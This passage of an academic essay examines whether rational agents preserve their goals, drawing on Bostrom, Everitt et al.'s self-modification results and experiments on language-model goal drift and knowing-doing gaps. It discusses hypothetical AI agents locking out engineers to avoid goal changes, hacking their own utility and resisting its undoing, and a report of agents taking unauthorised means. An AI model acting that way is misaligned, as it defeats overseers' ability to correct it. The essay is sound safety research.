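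If she hesitates for a minute after noon, while she could still press, she is already incoherent. The scope of a process requirement then matters for her as it did for the ruler, because only a wide-scope requirement lets her comply by dropping the goal.

Artificial agents may not be able to change their minds as Marian can. Suppose a robot's goal of fetching coffee is written into its code, and it has this goal until the code is edited. At ten o'clock it decides to run an editing program at eleven, which will replace coffee with tea. During that hour, its intentions conflict, because it intends to fetch coffee tomorrow and also intends to do something that it believes will prevent this. If it could give up the goal when it decided to run the program, it would be coherent, and the edit would only update the code to match. But it keeps the goal until the edit is made. So a robot that can change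 its goal only by editing itself seems unable to do so coherently, except where the edit serves the goal it already has, as in Bostrom's four situations.

The timing argument therefore works best for agents that can give up an end directly, such as Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agents. It works less well for the self-modifying agents that Omohundro and Bostrom mainly had in mind, because an agent has to start modifying itself before the modification takes effect.

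Other people's interference resembles the case of the button. Suppose an engineer is going to replace the robot's goal tonight, and the robot believes that it will fetch coffee tomorrow only if it now intends to lock her out. If it keeps the goal and doesn't intend to lock her out, it is means-end incoherent, as Marian is when she lets her goal lapse. It can be coherent without resisting the engineer only if it gives up the goal, stops believing that resistance is necessary, or had a more modest goal to begin with, such as fetching coffee until someone tells it to stop.

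### Judging the future by present or future utility

An expected-utility maximiser might seem able to escape its obligations as Marian does, by changing its utility function if it doesn't like what maximising its utility would take. Whether this makes sense depends on which function it uses to evaluate the change.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) models this choice formally. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second model, it chooses its next policy instead of its next utility function. The agent can make any modification at any time. No real agent could do that, but if an agent with this much freedom would not modify itself, a less capable one should not either.

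For an agent that will exist for two days, let *u*₁ be its present utility function and *u*₂ the one it will have on the second day. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be what has happened by the end of each day, and let γ be a number below 1 by which it discounts the second day. Judging the future by present utility means choosing whatever gives the highest value of

E[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂)]

while judging the future by future utility means, roughly, choosing whatever gives the highest value of

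E[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₂(*h*₂)]

Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day, and its current function assigns 1 unit of utility to each. On the first day, without making fewer paperclips, it can also switch to a function that assigns 1 unit to each cake and nothing to paperclips. It would then spend the second day making 15 cakes. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the machine keeps its function, it makes 10 paperclips on each day, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. If it switches, the value depends on how it evaluates the second day.

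| How the machine evaluates its options | Keeps paperclips | Switches to cakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By present utility, foreseeing that it will make cakes | 19 | 10 | Keeps its goal |
| By present utility, but assuming that it will go on making paperclips | 19 | 19 | Indifferent |
| By future utility | 19 | 23.5 | Switches |
| By the first day alone | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |

Everitt and his co-authors conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what its modifications will do and evaluates the future by its current utility function. Only the first machine in the table does both. The second might change its goal by accident, because it sees no difference between the options. The third has an incentive to find a goal that is easier to satisfy. The paper's example of the danger is an agent whose task is to play chess through a text interface.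 It discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum whatever happens. If it evaluates the future by its future utility function, it no longer has any interest in chess, but it does have an interest in preventing anyone from undoing the change.

Everitt and his co-authors also prove that if an agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function, *every* optimal policy for it is essentially non-modifying. The word "essentially" allows for harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster without changing its behavior. Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that a certain agent won't modify its utility function, but he assumed that it modifies itself only when this makes things strictly better. As Everitt and his co-authors point out, this shows only that *some* optimal policy leaves the function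 alone. An agent indifferent between that policy and one that changes the function could follow either.

This result is compatible with Bostrom's exceptions because it depends on two assumptions that don't always hold. Suppose someone offers the machine 12 paperclips, for delivery on the second day, if it switches to cakes. By its present function, switching is now worth 10 + 0.9 × 12 = 20.8, which is more than 19, so it should switch. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, therefore goes too far in claiming that a pure maximiser would never choose an action that it predicts will alter its utility function. The theorem still holds, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its self-modifications, and here the machine receives the paperclips only if it modifies itself. Several of Bostrom's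 exceptions likewise arise because other people can observe the agent's goals and respond to them. The theorem also assumes that utility functions take no account of modifications, which excludes an agent with goals about its own goals.

So a maximizer can't generally change what it values as a way of complying with the rule to maximize expected utility. The rule already applies on the first day, when the machine decides whether to switch. Unless someone compensates it, switching reduces expected utility from 19 to 10, even though the machine won't care about paperclips on the second day. If instrumental rationality means maximizing expected utility according to one's present utility function, the timing argument fails for this machine.

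Southan et al. could answer that the first formula assumes the agent should judge tomorrow's outcomes by today's function. That assumption fails if Ronya's only concern is to avoid failing at goals she has at the time of failing. She has no such failures whether she keeps her goal and eats the cake or drops her goal and declines it, so she is indifferent between keeping the goal and dropping it. But this is a strange concern, because an agent with it would be just as happy to have no goals at all. An agent that wants there to be paperclips, by contrast, has a reason to care whether anyone will be making them tomorrow.

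This Ronya differs from the machine that judges by future utility, because dropping her goal doesn't satisfy her any better than keeping it. She isn't myopic either. *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning* describes myopic planning as planning ahead without really thinking ahead, as when someone forms an intention without considering what will follow from it. Ronya may foresee Tuesday in complete detail but, unusually, she doesn't count what happens then against the choice she makes on Monday.

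### The stability of intentions

Even if no means-end requirement forbids Marian to drop her goal at noon, dropping it for no reason may seem to be a different fault. Bratman recognizes a norm of stability alongside the norms of consistency and means-end coherence. Roughly, someone violates it if she settles on a plan, still thinks her grounds for it are good enough, and abandons it anyway. Marian violates this norm if she still thinks blue is best and nothing else has changed, but not if she has decided that white would look better.

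The norm of stability rules out different failures from the means-end principles. Marian violates the means-end principles if she keeps her goal but doesn't take the means to it, but not if she drops the goal. She violates stability if she drops the goal without new grounds, but perhaps not if she keeps it and fails to act, since then she never reconsiders her plan. Some philosophers, such as Broome, reject any strong form of the norm of stability.

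It is doubtful whether the norm can support the goal-preservation thesis. Stable plans are useful partly because of people's limits. A very fast agent working alone could reasonably reconsider its plans much more often, though it would still need stable plans if others relied on it. The norm also applies only to agents that take themselves to have adequate grounds for what they intend. Marian wants a blue wall for some reason, such as matching the curtains. An agent that counts sand for the sake of counting sand may have no view about whether its grounds are adequate, and then it isn't clear what the norm would require of it.

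Stability is also less demanding than goal preservation. A man can be steadfast in his plans and still listen to people who might change his mind. If he avoided everyone who disagreed with him to keep his present aims, we would think him dogmatic. Bostrom's agent, by contrast, has a reason to prevent any change to its goal, including one that would come from hearing a good argument.

### Whether agents are likely to abandon their goals

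Even if Southan and co-authors are right that an agent may drop its goal without being irrational, it doesn't follow that many agents will. Nobody is required to keep a hobby, but most people who take up gardening don't quit right away. Bostrom's thesis is a prediction, and he says he is interested in intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, because it helps to predict what a system will do. An argument about what rationality permits can undermine his prediction only if the prediction depends on agents doing what rationality requires.

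To some extent it does, since he infers what intelligent agents are likely to pursue from what they have instrumental reason to pursue. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* divides this inference using Dmitri Gallow's distinction between the claim that some means are useful for a relevant range of goals and the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue those means. Marian's button is useful for getting the wall painted, but whether she will press it depends on how she responds to that fact, and she might lose heart.

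In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its intrinsic desires were selected at random. He finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that leave it more options later. So he agrees with Bostrom about goal preservation, although he thinks these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

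A simple example shows how random desires could favour their own preservation. Suppose an agent will choose between two outcomes tomorrow, and we assign each a random utility between 0 and 1. If the agent keeps its desires, it will choose the outcome that is better by its present standards, which is worth 2/3 on average. If its desires change at random overnight, it is equally likely to choose either outcome, so its choice is worth only 1/2 on average by those standards. Keeping its desires is therefore never worse for the agent and nearly always better.

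The advantage may be small, however. Suppose someone offers the agent a bonus of *c* for letting its desires change. It will keep them only if half the difference between the two utilities is greater than *c*, and for *c* up to 0.5 the probability of that is (1 − 2*c*)². With a bonus of 0.1, 64 per cent of these agents would keep their desires, and with a bonus of 0.2, 36 per cent would. This is a bias and not a requirement, and it disappears if the agent has no further choices to make, because its desires then won't affect what happens.

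Two papers from 2026 question how much results of this type can show. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues about what is optimal under most rearrangements of an agent's value function. The paper objects that we can infer little about how a given agent will behave from what happens under most rearrangements. A similar point applies to the 64 per cent, because developers don't select an agent's desires at random. If they succeeded in building an agent that welcomed correction, it wouldn't matter that most agents with random desires would have resisted.

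*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that agents usually have more than one goal. The paper is mainly about self-preservation, but its objection extends to goal preservation. Suppose a robot values fetching coffee at 10 and doing what its owner asks at 15, and its owner asks it to accept an update that will remove its interest in coffee. Refusing would serve the goal of fetching coffee, but the robot would give up something it values at 15 to keep something it values at 10, so it should accept. We can't infer that an action serves an agent's goals taken together just because it serves one of them, unless we know what the others are and how much weight they have.

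Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he examines some accounts based on probability and others based on fit. If promoting a goal means making its achievement more likely, we need to specify what we are comparing that likelihood with. Pressing the button promotes Marian's goal because she would otherwise lose that goal. If she would have kept it anyway, pressing would make no difference, and an agent's tendency to keep its goals by default would not show whether it would act to protect them.

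Some people expect artificial agents to protect their goals for reasons that have little to do with instrumental rationality. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic argued that developers are likely to build systems that judge the future by their present values, since humans roughly do this, current systems seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible and replied that the paper disputes only the claim that we should expect goal preservation from instrumental rationality alone. That is a large concession, because an agent that protects its goals out of something like habit could be as hard to correct as one that does so out of instrumental reasoning. But the critic's argument also covers less than Bostrom's. It depends on what developers happen to build, and it can be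 tested against how well existing systems keep their goals, whereas Bostrom wanted his argument to apply to minds that may be unlike any we know.

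## How consistently language-model agents take the means

Researchers have begun to test whether artificial agents keep their goals and take the means to them. Most tests use language models, programs trained to predict text, which become agents when someone gives them a written goal and lets them choose actions. Experimenters can record what the agent was told, what it wrote and what it did, but none of these is an intention. So if an agent leaves out a step that its assigned goal requires, there are at least four possible explanations. It may be means-end incoherent, it may have replaced the goal with another, it may not believe the step is necessary, or it may never have intended the goal.

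Most of these experiments concern agents that do too little. In August 2026, however, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had done too much by taking unauthorised means during an assigned task.

### Abilities that models have but don't fully use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked to what extent models use their abilities towards a given goal. In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height.

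The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They used the results to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building, and then calculated a score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. The model scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

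Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, though even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Measuring less can be sensible, since an obviously short block doesn't need five measurements, but most models also built worse towers than their abilities allowed. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without taking more.

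This is not clearly means-end incoherence. The models nearly always understood that they had to measure the blocks, and they did. They neglected to measure *enough*, but no particular extra measurement was necessary, just as no particular second of listening to the radio ruins Tenenbaum's cake. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark sounds more like akrasia, since the model seemed to think it should do something and then didn't do it. It may also have had a more modest end, because it described its goal as two towers of "roughly equal height", and one set of rough measurements might be enough for that.

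The models may also have had other ends. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to answer briefly and finish promptly. A model whose ends include both speed and tall towers might reasonably stop measuring early, just as the coffee robot goes without coffee when resisting shutdown would set back its other ends too much. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

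### Working out the right action and not taking it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied the "knowing-doing gap". The researchers tested Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, in games where it repeatedly chose between buttons with unknown payoffs. They asked the model to score each button with a standard algorithm and then press the one with the highest score. The algorithm gives a button a higher score the better it has paid and the less often the model has pressed it.

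Over 64 games of 50 presses each, the model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. But even after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent according to the paper's introduction).

If the model intended to follow the algorithm, this looks more like means-end incoherence than the towers did, because following the algorithm requires pressing the button with the highest score. But the point of the game is to earn as much as possible, and a player with that end might prefer a button that has already paid well. The model may have calculated the scores because the instructions told it to, without intending to act on them. When the researchers had it try every button first, it did almost as well as the algorithm, so it mainly had trouble with untried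 buttons, not with acting on its conclusions in general.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that some knowing-doing gaps arise because good strategies can require acting at random, which language models do badly even when they know the right probabilities. This is unlikely to explain Gemma2's choices, because one button normally has the best score. Weaker models may fail mainly at the calculation. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that, in a three-button version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B acted correctly on 41.6 per cent of the steps where it reasoned correctly, but it reasoned correctly on only 13.7 per cent of all steps, so it usually lacked a true belief about which button to press.

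More recent models can also understand a situation but handle it badly. In tests finished in July 2026, Deb and Krishnan (*STOCKTAKE*, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each run an importer's warehouse for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer from unreliable reports when, for example, a port was congested or demand had risen. Shipping a unit by sea normally cost $4 and took three weeks, flying it in cost $15, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

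A score of 0 meant doing as well as a simple rule that ignored the reports, and 1 meant doing as well as a program that drew statistically correct conclusions from them. All four models named between 84 and 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, while Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23, so the last two would have done better on average by following the simple rule.

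In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at a port but ordered nothing, even though it had been out of stock for two weeks. It explained that it already had 104 units in transit and that ordering more would only add to an oversized pipeline, although the congestion was holding up those units. It therefore seems to have recognized the congestion without believing that its goal required another order, which is a mistake about the means and not incoherence.

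GPT-5.4 may be a better candidate. In 87 per cent of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never used its option to lock in a rate, though it mentioned the spikes in its explanations. Even so, we would need to know that it thought locking in a rate was the only way to keep costs down. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes overreacted instead. It responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week.

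Deb and Krishnan also found that when problems persisted, the models ran out of stock in 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem. This figure is easy to misread because, overall, each model ran out less often in difficult weeks when it had missed the problem than when it had named it, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. Some shortages also resulted from orders placed weeks earlier, before the model knew what was coming.

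Declining to act can be reasonable too. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examines decisions about cancer treatment and reports how often models had the relevant knowledge but didn't commit to a decision. This gap ranged from 3.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1 per cent for Qwen 3.6-Plus. But the models with small gaps often committed more readily to the wrong treatment. A cautious model that recommends another consultation may have the end of avoiding serious mistakes and be taking a suitable means to it.

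### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent that takes the means to its end at first may later stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They told four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) to manage a simulated investment fund. The goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and emails then put pressure on the model to pursue the other goal, but none contained an instruction to switch.

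The main score, drift, is the fall under pressure in the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its goal. If that share is 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, drift is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

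In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested its new money correctly after the switch in all 240 runs. The other models drifted further from the emissions goal the longer they had pursued profits. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones, although the prompt told them to sell shares in companies with high emissions.

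At the end of some runs, Arike and colleagues asked the models what their goal was. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, usually stated a different goal from the one it had been given, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This suggests that GPT-4o mini had changed its end. If so, it was not means-end incoherent and, if the timing argument is right, it made no instrumental mistake by changing. But a model asked about its goal at the end of a run can reread the whole run, so it may describe the goal that best fits its past behaviour, whether or not it had that goal when it acted.

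The researchers also suspect that models copy patterns in their own earlier messages. When they replaced those messages with random strings, the models drifted more as the number of strings increased, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A model that buys oil shares only because it has been buying them may not intend to make a profit. But copying doesn't show that the model has lost its original end. Bratman's cyclist still intends to stop at the bookstore when he rides past it on autopilot.

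*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift under pressure alone. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been mismanaging, many of them continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

Several of these failures have different explanations. GPT-5-mini often fell short when the prompt did not say explicitly that the budget included shares the fund already held. It followed its goal consistently once the prompt made this clear, so it had probably lacked a belief about what the goal required. In another test, the researchers rewrote the instructions halfway through, replacing the goal of profit with low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that doesn't reason before answering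 carried on maximising profits. If they did not notice the change, they never intended to reduce emissions, so their failure to do so was not incoherent.

The most plausible case of means-end incoherence comes from a test in which the fund had to switch from low emissions to profit after 32 steps. Most of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly. But they didn't sell the environmental shares they already held, although the prompt said they had to use the whole budget, including those shares. So they seem to have had the end, and every opportunity to learn what it required, but they didn't take the means.

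### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Arike and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks it can be useful to predict a complex system by treating it as a rational agent with goals. They make no claims about the models' internal states. This approach is reasonable for measuring drift, but it makes incoherence hard to find. If we attribute whatever goals make an agent's behaviour look most rational, then when it leaves out a necessary step, we can always say it was pursuing something else.

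In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, move through a grid where it needed a key to get through a locked door to its goal. They estimated from its moves how much it valued each position, then measured how far its moves fell short according to those values. The estimates correctly predicted only 45.2 per cent of its moves from positions held back for testing, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent gap between the model's beliefs and its actions may therefore come from errors in the estimates. Researchers can avoid this by taking the goal from the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues do, but they then have to assume that the model adopted it.

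An agent may also intend the means but be unable to carry them out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Experimenters can do better by changing the situation and seeing how the agent responds. Suppose an agent has been told to switch from low emissions to profit, but keeps its environmental shares. The table shows roughly what we would expect under each explanation. The third column relies on researchers being able to copy a run and question the copy without disturbing the original.

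| Why it keeps the shares | Where it invests new money | What a copy says if asked whether its goal requires selling | What it does if told it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is means-end incoherent | In profitable shares | Yes | May sell, give up the goal or do neither |
| It has returned to the environmental goal | In environmental shares | No, its goal is low emissions | Keeps them, unless being told changes its goal |
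| It doesn't believe it has to sell | In profitable shares | No | Sells |
| It has neither goal and copies earlier steps | In environmental shares | Could say either | Hard to predict |

Behaviour alone can't distinguish the second explanation from the fourth, because an agent that copies its past and an agent that still has its old goal buy the same shares. It also can't easily distinguish the first from the third. If an agent sells when told to, it may have gained a new belief from the reminder or started using one it already had. The models that Menon and colleagues tested invested new money for profit, so incoherence and a missing belief are the most likely explanations. To decide between them, one would have to ask the models, in copies of those runs, whether the goal required selling.

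Even a copy's answer may be misleading. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which gpt-oss-20b tried to walk into a wall, although it correctly said the way was blocked when they asked about the same position separately. The model may not have been using that information when it moved. If it wasn't, then on Lee's view the requirement of coherence didn't apply to it. On Worsnip's view, it matters whether the model would change any of its attitudes once they were transparent to it, and asking it in a separate run doesn't test that.

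Researchers can also train a simple program, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal activity. A probe may show that the information is there, but not that the model relies on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) replies that a model that has accurate information but doesn't turn it into good actions already shows a gap between belief and action, whatever the mechanism. It adds that the same gap appears when the model has stated its belief in words. This is a fair definition for measuring performance, but means-end incoherence requires an actual belief, and a model doesn't necessarily believe all the information it contains.

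Another test by Okcu and colleagues comes closest to measuring intention. They interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. They count the model as committed to a move once its forced choice stops changing, which typically happened about halfway through its reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the model also announced a choice in its text, its forced choice had settled before the announcement. When the researchers gave it reasoning from a different decision, its forced choices followed that reasoning, so the text seems to influence what it does.

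This shows that a model can settle on an action before taking it, which is part of what we ordinarily mean by intending. But the commitment covers only the next move. The model received no record of its earlier moves, so it could keep a plan to fetch the key only by forming it again at each step. The student's intention to pass, by contrast, has to last until she needs to study.
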